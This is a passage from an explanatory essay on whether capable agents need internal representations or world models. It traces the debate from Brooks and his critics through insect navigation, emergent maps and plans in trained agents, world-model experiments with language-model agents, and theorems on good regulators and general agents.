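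They backed this up with a program for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The textbook method is to plan. To move three disks, the player first has to move the top two out of the way, which is a smaller version of the same puzzle, and the program keeps a list of these unfinished goals in memory. Vera and Simon described a program that keeps no such list. It finds the largest disk that isn't yet on the goal peg and tries to move it there. If another disk is in the way, it tries to move that one to the spare peg, and if something blocks that move, it deals with the new obstacle in the same way. After each move, it checks the pegs again. It solves the three-disk puzzle in seven moves, which is the minimum. If somebody moves a disk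 between the program's moves, it can carry on from the new position, whereas the planning program can't.

So a symbolic program can react to its situation just as Brooks wanted. People use both methods. According to Vera and Simon, beginners often solve the puzzle by looking, and tend to switch to planning moves for whole stacks as they improve. This doesn't fit well with the view that people rely on planning until they become skilled, although learning to drive does seem to follow that pattern.

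Clancey (1993) sharply criticised the broader claim about symbols in *Situated Action*, a response with the same main title. He complained that the definition lumps together vending machines, cats and people, so it no longer helps anyone design a robot or understand a brain. He also thought it confused the scientist's symbols with the agent's. Vera and Simon had written that DNA represents information symbolically. Clancey replied that a biologist can read a stretch of DNA as a code, but the animal that carries the DNA doesn't read it as meaning anything. He agreed that a scientist can describe any behaviour in symbols, but thought the interesting question was what such a description leaves out.

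Another dispute concerned ALVINN, a neural network that steered a driverless vehicle called Navlab. It learned by matching camera images of the road to a human driver's steering. Vera and Simon believed that ALVINN was symbolic too. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) replied in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems* that forcing ALVINN into the "already bulging symbolist tent" had stretched the theory too far.

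The critics were right about this. Simon's theory holds that being a symbol system is necessary and sufficient for intelligence. That is interesting only if some capable machines might not be symbol systems. Vera and Simon's full statement of the theory requires a system that can build complex structures out of patterns, then store and modify them in memory. Allen does none of this, and its signals have no parts that it can recombine.

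Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argued nearly the opposite, that neither Brooks's robots nor traditional programs contained representations in any interesting sense. The number 20 in a computer's memory looks like a representation because people read numbers, while the setting of a few logic gates does not. This difference does not affect how the machine works. If a programmer calls one data structure a "plan" and another an "intention", the labels have meaning only for the programmer. Müller concluded that Brooks had really rejected central control, the idea of an agent inside the machine that consults a model and gives orders.

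This conclusion depends on the strict requirement that a state represent something for the system itself, not just for its builders. If a function given by a designer is enough, as with the thermostat's strip, both kinds of machine have representations. Müller's diagnosis of Brooks holds up either way, because Allen and Shakey differed in how they were organized, whether both had representations or neither did. Toto supports the same reading, since it had a map but no central program to use it.

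### Problems that are hungry for representation

In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio accepted that a creature could do many things without representations, but argued that some problems require them. They called these problems "representation-hungry" and described two groups. The first involves things that are absent, don't exist or might have happened but didn't. Planning next year's holiday and regretting last year's are examples. The second involves properties shared by things that have no common physical appearance. Stolen goods can look, sound and smell like anything, so no sensor can directly detect that they are stolen.

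Defenders of representation reasoned that if a creature adjusts its behaviour to something that isn't affecting its senses, something inside the creature must stand in for that thing. They also reasoned that if it treats a stolen watch and a stolen bicycle alike, it must have an internal state that both objects produce, even though they have almost nothing in common except being stolen.

However, this argument is easy to overextend, because preparing for something absent doesn't always require representing it. A bird that flies south when the days get shorter is preparing for a winter that hasn't arrived, but it doesn't need to represent the winter, because natural selection has connected the shorter days to the flight. Flexible behaviour towards absent things, such as changing a holiday plan on hearing that the hotel has closed, does seem to require a stand-in. The stand-in can be outside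 the head, like a note on the door, but the note is useless to anyone who can't connect the marks to what they are about. Some philosophers still hold that nobody has shown that explanations without representation can only account for simple behaviour. They are right that Clark and Toribio offered no proof, but it is up to them to explain how someone could change the holiday plan without representation.

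### The steam engine's governor

A year later, Tim van Gelder made the strongest philosophical case against representation. He asked what the mind could be if it isn't a computer, and answered with James Watt's governor, an eighteenth-century device. A steam engine that drives machinery has to turn at a constant speed, and the governor keeps it steady as the steam pressure and the load change.

The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle. Two arms with heavy metal balls at their ends hang from the top of the spindle on hinges. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve, so as the arms rise the valve closes, less steam gets through and the engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens. If θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, and ω is the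 speed of the engine, the arms obey this equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here n is the gearing between the flywheel and the spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. The first term swings the arms outwards, the second pulls them back down and the third damps their motion. At a steady speed the arms settle where the first two terms cancel out, which gives

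cos θ = g / (l(nω)²)

With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and about 60 degrees at 60 turns a minute.

Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one, which measures the engine's speed, compares it with the target, works out how much to adjust the valve, makes the adjustment and starts again. The computational governor has separate parts for separate subtasks, passes representations between them and works in a cycle of steps. Bechtel reports in *Dynamics and Decomposition* that van Gelder thought a device with any one of these features will usually have the others. In his view, Watt's governor has none of them. The engine's speed continually changes the angle of the arms while that angle, through the valve, continually changes the speed, with no separate step in which the arms measure the speed and then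 report it.

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, though it may seem obvious that it does. He argued that the equations explain everything the governor does without any reference to representation, so the word adds nothing. The angle does correlate with the speed, but many things correlate without one representing the other. Even this correlation holds only when the engine is running steadily, because the arms take time to catch up after a sudden change. He also thought that angle and speed influence each other too closely and continuously for one to stand in for the other.

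In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), the philosopher William Bechtel argued that people who describe the mind as a system of quantities that change together over time are wrong to think they have done without stand-ins. In his view, the angle of the arms represents the speed, because the valve can't respond to the speed directly and responds to the angle instead, and Watt put the arms there for that purpose. Bechtel also distinguished whether something stands in for something else from what format it has. A representation doesn't have to be a sentence or a number in a register, so the angle can be one.

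If someone props the governor's arms up with a stick, the valve closes and the engine slows down, even if it was already running too slowly. This supports Bechtel, because the natural explanation is that the governor is responding as if the engine were going fast. The angle of the arms carries information about the speed, the linkage uses that information, and because the arms have a function, they can misrepresent the speed. Their delay after a sudden change isn't a serious objection, since a thermometer also takes time to catch up. By the ordinary standard, the governor contains a representation for the same reasons the thermostat does.

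However, that standard may be too easy to meet. Tonneau, reviewing a book by William Ramsey, warns that people who use the word "representation" loosely enough can say that anything relies on representations, even a stomach digesting food. Someone who agrees with Ramsey that a detector is just a link in a causal chain will say the same about the arms. The philosopher Anthony Chemero has asked what talk of representation adds once we have the equations. One answer is that it explains what the arms are for and which faults would make the engine run at the wrong speed. The equations alone don't identify faults, because they would describe a broken governor as well as a working one.

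Van Gelder's example also supports his larger argument less than it first appears to. He claimed only that minds might work like the governor, not that the governor thinks. But the engine's speed always acts physically on the governor's arms. The governor never has to deal with an engine in another building, or with what would happen if someone doubled the load tomorrow. So even if van Gelder is right that the angle of the arms represents nothing, it doesn't follow that a mind could plan a holiday in the same way.

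### What form must representations take?

Meanwhile, supporters of representation were arguing among themselves about neural networks. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published the most influential attack on connectionism, the approach that models the mind with such networks. They argued that the representations in networks had the wrong structure, not that connectionists rejected representation.

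The defenders began with the fact that human thought is systematic, so that anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. If thoughts have parts, as sentences do, this is easy to explain, because both thoughts use the same parts in a different order. But suppose a network has one unit for "Jerry loves Paul" and another for "Paul loves Jerry". The units share no parts, so someone could build the network with just one of them. If minds worked this way, it would be a coincidence that people always have both abilities.

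This creates a dilemma for connectionists. If their networks have no representations with recombinable parts, they can't explain why thought is systematic. If the networks do have such representations, Fodor and Pylyshyn said, they are just symbol systems built out of neuron-like units. That might interest people who study the brain, but it would leave the symbolic theory of the mind unchanged, just as a program stays the same when it runs on a different chip.

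Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already tried many times to build networks with structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, looked for a way between the two options in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. He proposed that the numbers in a network stand for fine-grained features below the level of the concepts people consciously use. On this view, *coffee* would be a pattern over many small features rather than a single unit.

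He also showed how such patterns could have parts. Let **j** and **p** be lists of numbers for Jerry and Paul, and let **a** and **b** be lists for the roles of lover and beloved, chosen to have length one and to be at right angles to each other. The network can then store "Jerry loves Paul" as the sum

S = **j** **a**ᵀ + **p** **b**ᵀ

where each product is a grid of numbers that combines a person with a role. Multiplying S by **a** gives back **j**, so the network can recover who does the loving. Swapping **j** and **p** gives "Paul loves Jerry". Both people are spread across the same grid, and no single unit stands for either of them.

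Fodor's side replied that the network contains only the total, so the parts of such a sum aren't really present in it the way words are present in a sentence. They added that a network could have this structure but didn't have to, so its design still fails to explain why thought is always systematic. The same objection applies to symbolic programs, because a programmer could write one that accepts "Jerry loves Paul" and rejects "Paul loves Jerry". Smolensky's method does show that the dilemma leaves out networks that have recombinable parts but no separate symbols. The behaviour of such a network may depend on details of the numbers that no symbolic description captures. The method doesn't settle whether a network would learn anything like this from examples, which researchers later investigated by looking for circuits that bind variables.

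### What should a fluent machine contain?

None of these writers had a machine that used language well, but their views imply something about what we should find inside one.

Kirsh's view implies that a machine that uses language will have concepts. For example, it should have an internal state for *red* that it uses for both apples and paint, and that it can combine with the idea of something that isn't red to work out what would follow if it were. He left open whether such states would look like symbols. Müller also thought language use depends directly on representation, and he listed it among the abilities that seem hard to achieve without central control. But he warned that this might be a prejudice of traditional cognitive science, and a machine that talked well without a central controller would support that warning.

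Fodor and Pylyshyn made the riskier prediction that a network without recombinable parts would have odd gaps, understanding one sentence but not another made from the same words. If a network had no such gaps, they would expect it to contain a symbol system. Smolensky would also expect it to contain parts, but spread over many units and only approximately described by rules. Vera and Simon would expect symbols too, but they define symbols so broadly that almost anything in the machine would count, so their prediction could hardly fail.

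If van Gelder is right, the useful description of a language model will be of how its quantities change together, and saying what its states represent will add little. His view would be hard to defend if researchers could identify what a state supposedly represents, change the state, and correctly predict how the model's answers would change.

Clark and Toribio's argument implies that a fluent machine will need internal stand-ins, since most conversation is about things that are absent or abstract. But a machine that deals only in text can have the word "Paris" in its input even though the city is absent. If it can converse using only that word's relations to other words, it might need a stand-in for the word but not for the city.

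## How far have robots, animals and software agents got without a model of the world?

Brooks thought building things would settle the argument. Since the early 1990s, engineers have built many robots and programs that act with little or no model of their surroundings, and biologists have studied the inner workings of the insects he used as his standard.

### Robots that clean and walk

After Allen, Brooks built a small walking robot called Genghis. According to the website A History of AI, two people put it together in twelve weeks with model-aeroplane servos for legs, and each leg had its own chip that responded to sensors instead of to a central plan. The same approach reached homes in 2002 with the Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner from iRobot, a company Brooks had co-founded. The first Roomba layered simple behaviours and had no map of the room. It drove in spirals, followed walls, and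 changed direction when it bumped into something.

The Roomba showed that a useful robot can do without a map, and millions of people bought one. But it cleaned inefficiently, because it found its way by bumping into things and had little way to tell floor it had covered from floor it hadn't. It crossed some patches repeatedly and missed others for a long time. Where the robot has been is a fact about the past, and Clark and Toribio had said that a creature needs an internal stand-in for such facts.

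In 2015 iRobot released a Roomba that builds a map with a camera. It could clean in straight rows, return to its dock when the battery ran low and carry on where it had stopped. Its method, simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), deals with a circular problem, because the robot needs a map to work out where it is but needs to know where it is to draw the map. The usual solution is to estimate the positions of the robot and the landmarks together, as Webb (2019) describes in *The internal maps of insects*.

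The robot first estimates its position from how far its wheels have turned. Wheels slip, so the error grows. When the camera picks up a landmark, such as the corner of a doorway, the robot compares where the landmark appears with where the map puts it, and adjusts its estimates to reduce the disagreement. Suppose the wheels put the robot x₁ = 10 metres from its dock, with a typical error of σ₁ = 1 metre, while a landmark puts it at x₂ = 9 metres, with a typical error of σ₂ = 0.5 metres. If the two errors are independent, the best combined estimate gives more weight to the more reliable figure:

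x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) = (10 + 36) / 5 = 9.2 metres

The typical error of this estimate is about 0.45 metres, smaller than the error of either original estimate. In practice the landmark's position is uncertain too, so the robot corrects the map at the same time. The largest correction comes when the robot recognises a place from early in its trip, before much error had built up. It can then correct its estimate of the whole path since then, which roboticists call loop closure.

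So the defenders of representation were right about cleaning a house. But a robot with a map doesn't have to work as Shakey did. A mapping Roomba still backs away from the top of the stairs without planning. Webb notes that self-driving cars, which travel much further, often keep accurate geometry only for the area nearby and link areas in a network, much as Toto linked its landmarks.

In 2020, engineers at ETH Zurich reported that their four-legged robot ANYmal could cross mud, snow and loose rubble without a camera or a map of the ground. They had trained a neural network in simulation to convert readings from the robot's joints and body into leg movements. This is close to what Brooks wanted, but the network also receives a short record of recent readings, because a single reading doesn't show whether a foot is slipping or has caught on a step. The simulator is a model in Craik's sense,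 since the robot can fall there without harm, but the engineers used it during training and the robot walks without it. Learned walking therefore supports Brooks's view that a robot doesn't need a model of the terrain while it walks, but not the view that it needs no memory.

### The fly's compass

Brooks hoped to reach insect-level intelligence within two years. Three decades later, *Robots with insect brains* (Webb, 2020) still called a robot with an insect's competence "an engineer's dream". Part of the reason may be that insects do more internal processing than Brooks allowed for.

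In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) fixed a fruit fly's head in place and let the fly walk on a ball floating on air. When the fly turned the ball, the scene on a surrounding screen turned too, much as it would if the fly were walking freely. Using a microscope, they recorded neurons arranged around a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. Only one section of the ring was active at a time, and this "bump" of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned, like a compass needle.

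A scene with many features still produced one bump, about 85 degrees wide compared with 82 for the single bright stripe shown first. If the bump were a kind of picture of the scene, the pattern should have been wider or more complicated. In complete darkness, the bump kept following the fly's turns using only signals from the fly's own movement, although errors gradually built up. When the fly stood still in the dark, its last heading sometimes persisted in the ring for more than 30 seconds.

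These recordings show that the ring carries information about heading, but not that the fly uses it. Later experiments tested whether the fly does by intervening in the circuit. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (Nature, 2017) identified neurons that push the bump one way or the other, and showed that the fly's compass doesn't work properly in the dark without them. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, experimenters stimulated such neurons to make the bump jump while the fly was apparently trying to walk straight. The fly usually turned soon afterwards, as if it had been pushed off course, and in 40% of trials the turn brought the bump back to where it had been.

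Other cells hold the direction the fly is trying to go. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, researchers used light to move this goal signal back and forth between two places that should correspond to roughly opposite directions. The flies switched between two headings that were 166 degrees apart on average. An animal that encodes its current and desired directions in a common framework can steer by comparing the two, as *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* explains.

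By the ordinary standard, the fly represents its heading. The bump carries that information, the fly steers by it, and when an experimenter makes the bump jump, the fly turns away from a correct course. This is strong evidence against Brooks's view that representations exist only in the mind of the observer. But he was right that an insect couldn't be doing complex symbolic mathematics. The fly compares two patterns of activity, which doesn't require sentence-like symbols.

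### Do insects have maps?

Ants and bees also keep track of how far they have gone. By combining heading with speed, an ant maintains a running estimate of its position relative to the nest, a process called path integration. If it moves at speed vₜ in direction θₜ at each step, its position is

P = (Σ vₜ cos θₜ, Σ vₜ sin θₜ)

and −P points straight home, no matter how crooked the outward journey was. The insect can also store the value of P at a feeder and later steer so as to reduce the difference between the stored value and the current one. This is enough to produce shortcuts the insect has never taken. Suppose a bee has visited one feeder 30 metres north of the hive and another 40 metres east. If it finds the first one empty, the difference between the two positions is 30 metres south and 40 metres east, so the bee can fly 50 metres directly to the second.

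Webb's review considers how much insect behaviour these two abilities and a memory for views can explain. An insect stores views while facing or moving towards a goal, and later turns until the scene looks most familiar. It doesn't have to identify a landmark or remember which view comes next. Each of the three systems produces a steering direction, and the insect follows a weighted combination of them, much as Allen combined its headings with the push from obstacles. Cruse and Wehner (2011) had already built a similar neural network in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, with a bank of independent landmark memories and no global map.

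Webb accepts that such an insect has a kind of geometric map, because its own position and the positions of its feeders share one set of coordinates. But the views it remembers have no coordinates, so recognising one doesn't tell the insect where it is. The insect also can't plan a route through several places.

One experiment with ants fits this model well. When researchers carried ants away from the nest and set them down in familiar surroundings, the ants found their way home by sight. Their path integration kept running, so by the time they got home it was pointing them back towards the release point. When the researchers then moved them to unfamiliar ground, the ants followed that useless direction. An ant that could look up its position from the view would have corrected the error.

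Bees are harder to explain without a model of the world. In a 2005 experiment, Randolf Menzel and colleagues caught trained bees at a feeder and released them somewhere else. The bees flew where their path integration directed them and searched for a while. Some then flew fairly directly to the feeder, although they had never learned a route there from that spot. They seem to have recognised where they were and worked out the direction. However, bees caught as they left the hive for food did not take such shortcuts. In another famous experiment, bees refused to follow a dance that directed them to food in the middle of a lake, as if they had checked the location against a map, but in a later replication they did follow it.

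Webb concludes that it is simpler to assume that views and positions are separate, since many studies have looked for a connection and found none. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* adds that nobody has found cells in insects comparable to those in the rat's hippocampus, though different cells might serve the same function. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee as foundation for flexible navigation* gives more support to the idea of maps, but these maps are made of stored vectors. It estimates the limit on the number of vectors from the 15 to 20 suitable cells in each half of a bumblebee's brain.

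Insect navigation supports Brooks's argument against central planning, since insects navigate well with separate systems that all influence steering. But it weakens his argument against representation. An ant that runs straight home across featureless desert can't be using the world as its own model, because nothing in front of it shows where home is.

### Maps and plans that nobody built in

A neural network trained only to reach a goal is a cleaner test of whether representation is useful than the Roomba or the fly, because nobody trains it to build a representation. Engineers gave the Roomba its map, and evolution shaped the fly over a very long time. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its weights to get more of them.

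Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, used this method to train agents to find their way around virtual copies of real houses. Each agent received the coordinates of its goal and could sense only its own movement, so it could detect a wall only by trying to move forward and not getting as far as it should. Agents were rewarded for approaching and reaching the goal, and nothing in the network's design encouraged them to make a map.

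In houses they had never visited, the blind agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time, about as often as an agent with a depth camera, but their routes were much less direct. Navigation researchers measure directness with a score that is 100% if the agent always reaches the goal by the shortest path. The blind agents scored 62.9% and the sighted one 83%. The experiment also included a reactive, insect-inspired method that heads for the goal and follows the wall whenever it hits one. It always arrived but scored only 46%, even with instructions on whether to turn left or right at each wall.

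The blind agents almost never succeeded without memory, and they did better the more past steps they could draw on, up to about a thousand steps, or 89 metres of walking. To find out what was in the memory, Wijmans and colleagues let one agent walk to a goal, then copied its final memory into a second agent trained to start with such a memory. The second agent skipped the first one's detours and took shortcuts through places the first had never visited, and it did equally well walking the route backwards. It scored 85%, 13 points more than a second agent that started with an empty memory.

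The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the memory. On average, the overlap between the drawn and real floor plans was 32.5% of the total area covered by the two together, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained agent led along the same path. The drawings are rough and come partly from what the drawing network had learned about houses in general, such as that corridors have two parallel walls.

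The blind agents are good evidence that a map can arise because it is useful, which supports the defenders of representation. But two further results show that one doesn't always arise. When the researchers trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the best routes, so it always succeeded there and always failed in new houses. They also found no conclusive evidence of a map in the memories of sighted agents, and suspect that sight offers easier solutions. As far as anyone can tell, this second result supports Brooks, since he would have expected an agent that can see the way to have less need to remember it.

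Planning is a harder test than navigation. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse but can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck for good. Kirsh had said that reacting to the situation works only when a good-looking move won't cause disaster later, but in Sokoban such moves often make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban well. "Model-free" means that the designers gave the agent no component for predicting what its actions would do. The agent has three layers of memory cells and updates them three times before each move. The researchers trained linear probes on its activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the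 direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than the same kind of probe given only the board, so their accuracy didn't come simply from computing the moves from the board.

When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they form paths from boxes to targets. The paths grow over successive updates, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the agent starts on an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, and the arrows shift to a longer one. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it fifteen extra updates.

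To check that the agent acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations g at chosen squares:

g′ = g + w

Here w is the direction that the probe associates with a particular prediction. They added the direction for "never" on the short route and the one for taking the long route at its start. In the last layer, this made the agent walk the long way round in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random directions of the same size. They got it to push a box the long way in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random directions.

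Critics could object that the agent, like Pengi, sees the whole board in a clean symbolic form, and Bush and colleagues say it remains open whether agents in general learn to plan. The probes also show only what the agent expects to happen under its current plan, which is less than a full predictive model of every possible action. Still, the agent has internal states about future events and uses them, which clearly supports the defenders of representation. The results favor Brooks on how to build such an agent, because agents of this design have outperformed MuZero, a well-known program with an explicit world model, at this game.

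### Software that looks things up

In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni proposed operating systems as a test bed and claimed that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He worried that the mechanics of seeing and moving would distract researchers from the questions he cared about. His group at the University of Washington was developing a software robot, or "softbot", that worked in the UNIX operating system. This led them to study how to plan with incomplete information and how to alternate between planning and acting. Unlike SHRDLU, a softbot can't start with a complete description of its world, because there are too many files and other people keep changing them.

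Today's coding agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer, also tend to follow Brooks's advice to use the world as its own best model. In their case, the world is a project's files. To fix a bug, an agent typically searches the project for a function's name, opens the matching files, makes a change, runs the tests and reads the error messages. If it needs a file again, it often rereads it. This way, it doesn't have to hold the whole project in memory, and it sees any changes a colleague has just made.

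The approach works especially well in software because many mistakes there are easy to undo. Unlike Craik's engineer, a coding agent can try a change by running the real program, then reverse it if the tests fail. It can't reverse sending an email or deleting a customer's records in this way, so predicting the result first would help in those cases. The agent also needs some idea of how programs are usually organised to know what to search for. Coding agents therefore support Brooks's view that an agent needn't keep a detailed copy of its surroundings, but they don't show that the language model choosing the commands contains no representations.

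An agent also can't always choose the right action from what it currently observes. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* with a small game called ForkWorld. The agent walks along a corridor to a fork and has to go to the upper or lower end, as instructed. In half of the games the up and down controls are swapped, and the agent isn't told which kind of game it is in. The two kinds look identical at the fork, so an agent that responds only to its current observation must treat them alike and will go wrong in one of them.

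The agent can find out which kind of game it is in by trying a control and seeing what happens, but this helps only if it remembers the result. Agents without memory succeeded in 19% of games, compared with the 50% that guessing would give, because contradictory lessons in training left them hesitating at the fork. Agents with some memory succeeded in 75% to 88%. When the researchers told an agent without memory which kind of game it was in, it always succeeded.

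On an agent's first visit to the fork, a probe of its internal states could not tell the two kinds of game apart better than chance. Once the agent had gone down one arm and come back, the probe was right 97% to 100% of the time for agents with memory, and still at chance for those without. The best agent with memory kept only a window of three steps, so ForkWorld doesn't require anything like a full map. The result supports the defenders of representation on the narrow point that an agent has to remember whatever it needs for its choice and can't currently observe. Yamin and colleagues also prove a general version of this point, one of several theorems about what capable agents must contain.

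### When does an added world model help?

If language-model agents get this far by looking things up, engineers might improve them by adding a separate model that predicts the effects of an action before the agent takes it. Recent experiments suggest that whether this helps depends on what kind of prediction the model makes.

Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, a paper for a conference in May 2027, distinguish predicting what usually follows an action from predicting what the action causes. Imagine a shop whose staff request express delivery only for goods already in the warehouse. The records will show that express requests lead to next-day delivery. An agent that learns this pattern will expect the same when it requests express delivery for something out of stock, and it will be wrong. In symbols, if X is what the agent can observe, A its action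 and Y the result,

P(Y | X, A = a) ≠ P(Y | X, do(A = a))

where "do" means that the agent chooses the action itself, whatever led people to choose it in the past. The two sides can differ whenever something unobserved, such as the stock level, influences both the action and the result. More records of the same kind won't close the gap, because the staff's habits are in all of them.

Song and Cai tested their own method against agents with no added model and agents with a model that had learned typical sequences of events. Their method looks for evidence of which parts of a system respond when the agent acts on another part, and uses these links to check each proposed action. The two tests were ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and τ-bench, in which the agent handles customer requests for a shop and an airline.

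| Share of tasks completed | No added model | Sequence model | Causal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 41.8% | 37.3% | 49.6% |
| Shop (τ-bench) | 38.1% | 33.3% | 54.9% |
| Airline (τ-bench) | 18.2% | 33.3% | 39.1% |

The sequence model made the agent worse in two of the three settings, while the causal method helped in all three. But a correct model wasn't enough by itself. Agents given the true causal structure completed only 42.5% of the household tasks, barely more than agents with no model. In a separate test on τ-bench, just highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of such agents from 45% to 75% by getting them to use the correct information they already had.

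These differences may not all be reliable. On the household tasks, the causal method's lead over no model is about ten tasks out of 134, and Song and Cai describe most of their agent results as targeted comparisons rather than precise rankings. Their runs cost only a cent or two each, which suggests they used a fairly cheap language model. A stronger one might already predict many of these effects.

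Language models can also serve as the added world model. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of them on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations trade, build and fight over hundreds of turns. The researchers could save a game, change one thing and run it again, so they knew what each change caused. The models were fairly good at continuing trends, and most predicted better than chance whether a change would raise or lower a quantity. They were poor at predicting by how much. In the main setting, all eleven had larger errors than if they had always predicted no effect.

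Even so, their forecasts and advice helped. Across 76 games, a fixed agent scored higher on average when another language model advised it. In a separate comparison of four advisers, Kimi K3 was the best at forecasting trends, but its plans did slightly worse than ones the agent had revised by itself. Plans from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did better than the agent's own revisions, and those two models were the best at inferring what the game kept hidden, such as how aggressive a rival was. In one game, Opus found that the agent had treated a conditional risk of losing a city as a certainty. It advised spending the remaining gold on a single fortified defender, and the agent kept two cities that it would otherwise have lost.

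The results from adding world models therefore give Kirsh's side some support, because anticipating what a rival will do was first on his list of things that people can't do by reacting. But the results also support one of Brooks's old warnings, because in the shop and household tests an agent with a misleading model did worse than an agent with none.

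## Can it be proved that a capable agent must contain a world model?

Experiments can show that one trained agent built a map and another managed without one, but only a mathematical proof could show that every capable agent must have one. In 1970, well before Brooks built his first robot, two researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, published what looked like such a proof.

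### The good regulator

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to show that controlling anything well requires building a model of it. They had in mind regulators as different as an airport's control tower and an animal's brain, and hoped to give the study of the brain a theoretical foundation.

In their set-up, the system is in some state s, the regulator makes a response r, and the two together fix the outcome. A good regulator keeps the outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning that their entropy is as low as it can be. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators gives one fixed response to each state of the system, so that

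r = h(s)

for some function h.

The proof is short. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. If it always gave the response that leads to the more common outcome, the outcomes would become more predictable, so it wasn't one of the best regulators. All the responses that a best regulator makes to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them without changing that outcome.

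Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because a function h maps the system's states to its responses. But as Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025), h can be constant. By this definition, a night porter who keeps the door locked no matter who knocks is a model of the street, because the outcome is always the same and his response is a function of who is outside. Success is also measured oddly, by how predictable the outcome is, so a control tower that made every plane crash in the same way would count as fully successful. Even when h isn't constant, it only specifies what to do in each state, not what would happen if the regulator did something else.

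Conant and Ashby conceded part of this. They wrote that some of the best regulators might not be models, though they called those regulators unnecessarily complex, so their proof does not support the word "every" in their title. They also worried that, with so many definitions of "model" available, someone could make almost any claim of this kind true by choosing the right one.

### An answer to Brooks

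Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, whom they interpret as proposing that all intelligent behaviour can emerge without explicit representations. They conclude that there is no such shortcut to a general agent, because any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in and has at least two actions to choose from. For each state and action, every possible next state has a fixed probability. A world model is a list of estimates of these probabilities.

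A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then, in the next step, turning on the dishwasher. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault, and the better choice depends on which is more likely to succeed.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If its failure rate is d, its probability of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 1 − d times that of the best possible agent. So if the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and d is 0.5, this agent has to achieve it at least 40% of the time.

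Now let P be the true probability of some transition, and P̂ the estimate that an outsider can work out from the agent's choices alone. Richens and colleagues proved that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with d = 0.5, the error at depth 11 is at most √(0.5/5), or about 0.32. The estimate could then be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.82, which is nearly useless. At depth 101, the error is at most √(0.5/50), or 0.10. An accurate model can be recovered even from a very unreliable agent if the agent can handle long enough goals. With d = 0.99, the agent only has to succeed 1% as often as the best possible agent, and the error bound still falls to 0.10 at depth 5,001.

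The theorem is weaker for rare events. If a machine breaks down once in every hundred uses, P is 0.01, and an agent with d = 0.5 at depth 101 could have an error of about 0.02, twice the probability itself. The agent could therefore meet this standard of competence without having learned how often the machine breaks down.

### How choices reveal a model

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens with probability P when pushed. The robot presses a red or a green button, then pushes the door 50 times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times; if it pressed green, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times.

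If k is 50, red is certain to succeed. If k is 0, green is almost certain to succeed, unless the door hardly ever opens. As k goes up, a perfect agent switches from green to red when k reaches the median number of openings. If it switches at 35, the estimate of P is (35 − ½)/50, or 0.69. An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong value of k, but not one far from the right value. With d = 0.5, it can choose the less likely option only if that option has at least a one in three chance of success. An outsider can recover the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and result. Each push counts as two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result. The button adds one more, so 50 pushes make a goal of depth 101 and five pushes make one of depth 11.

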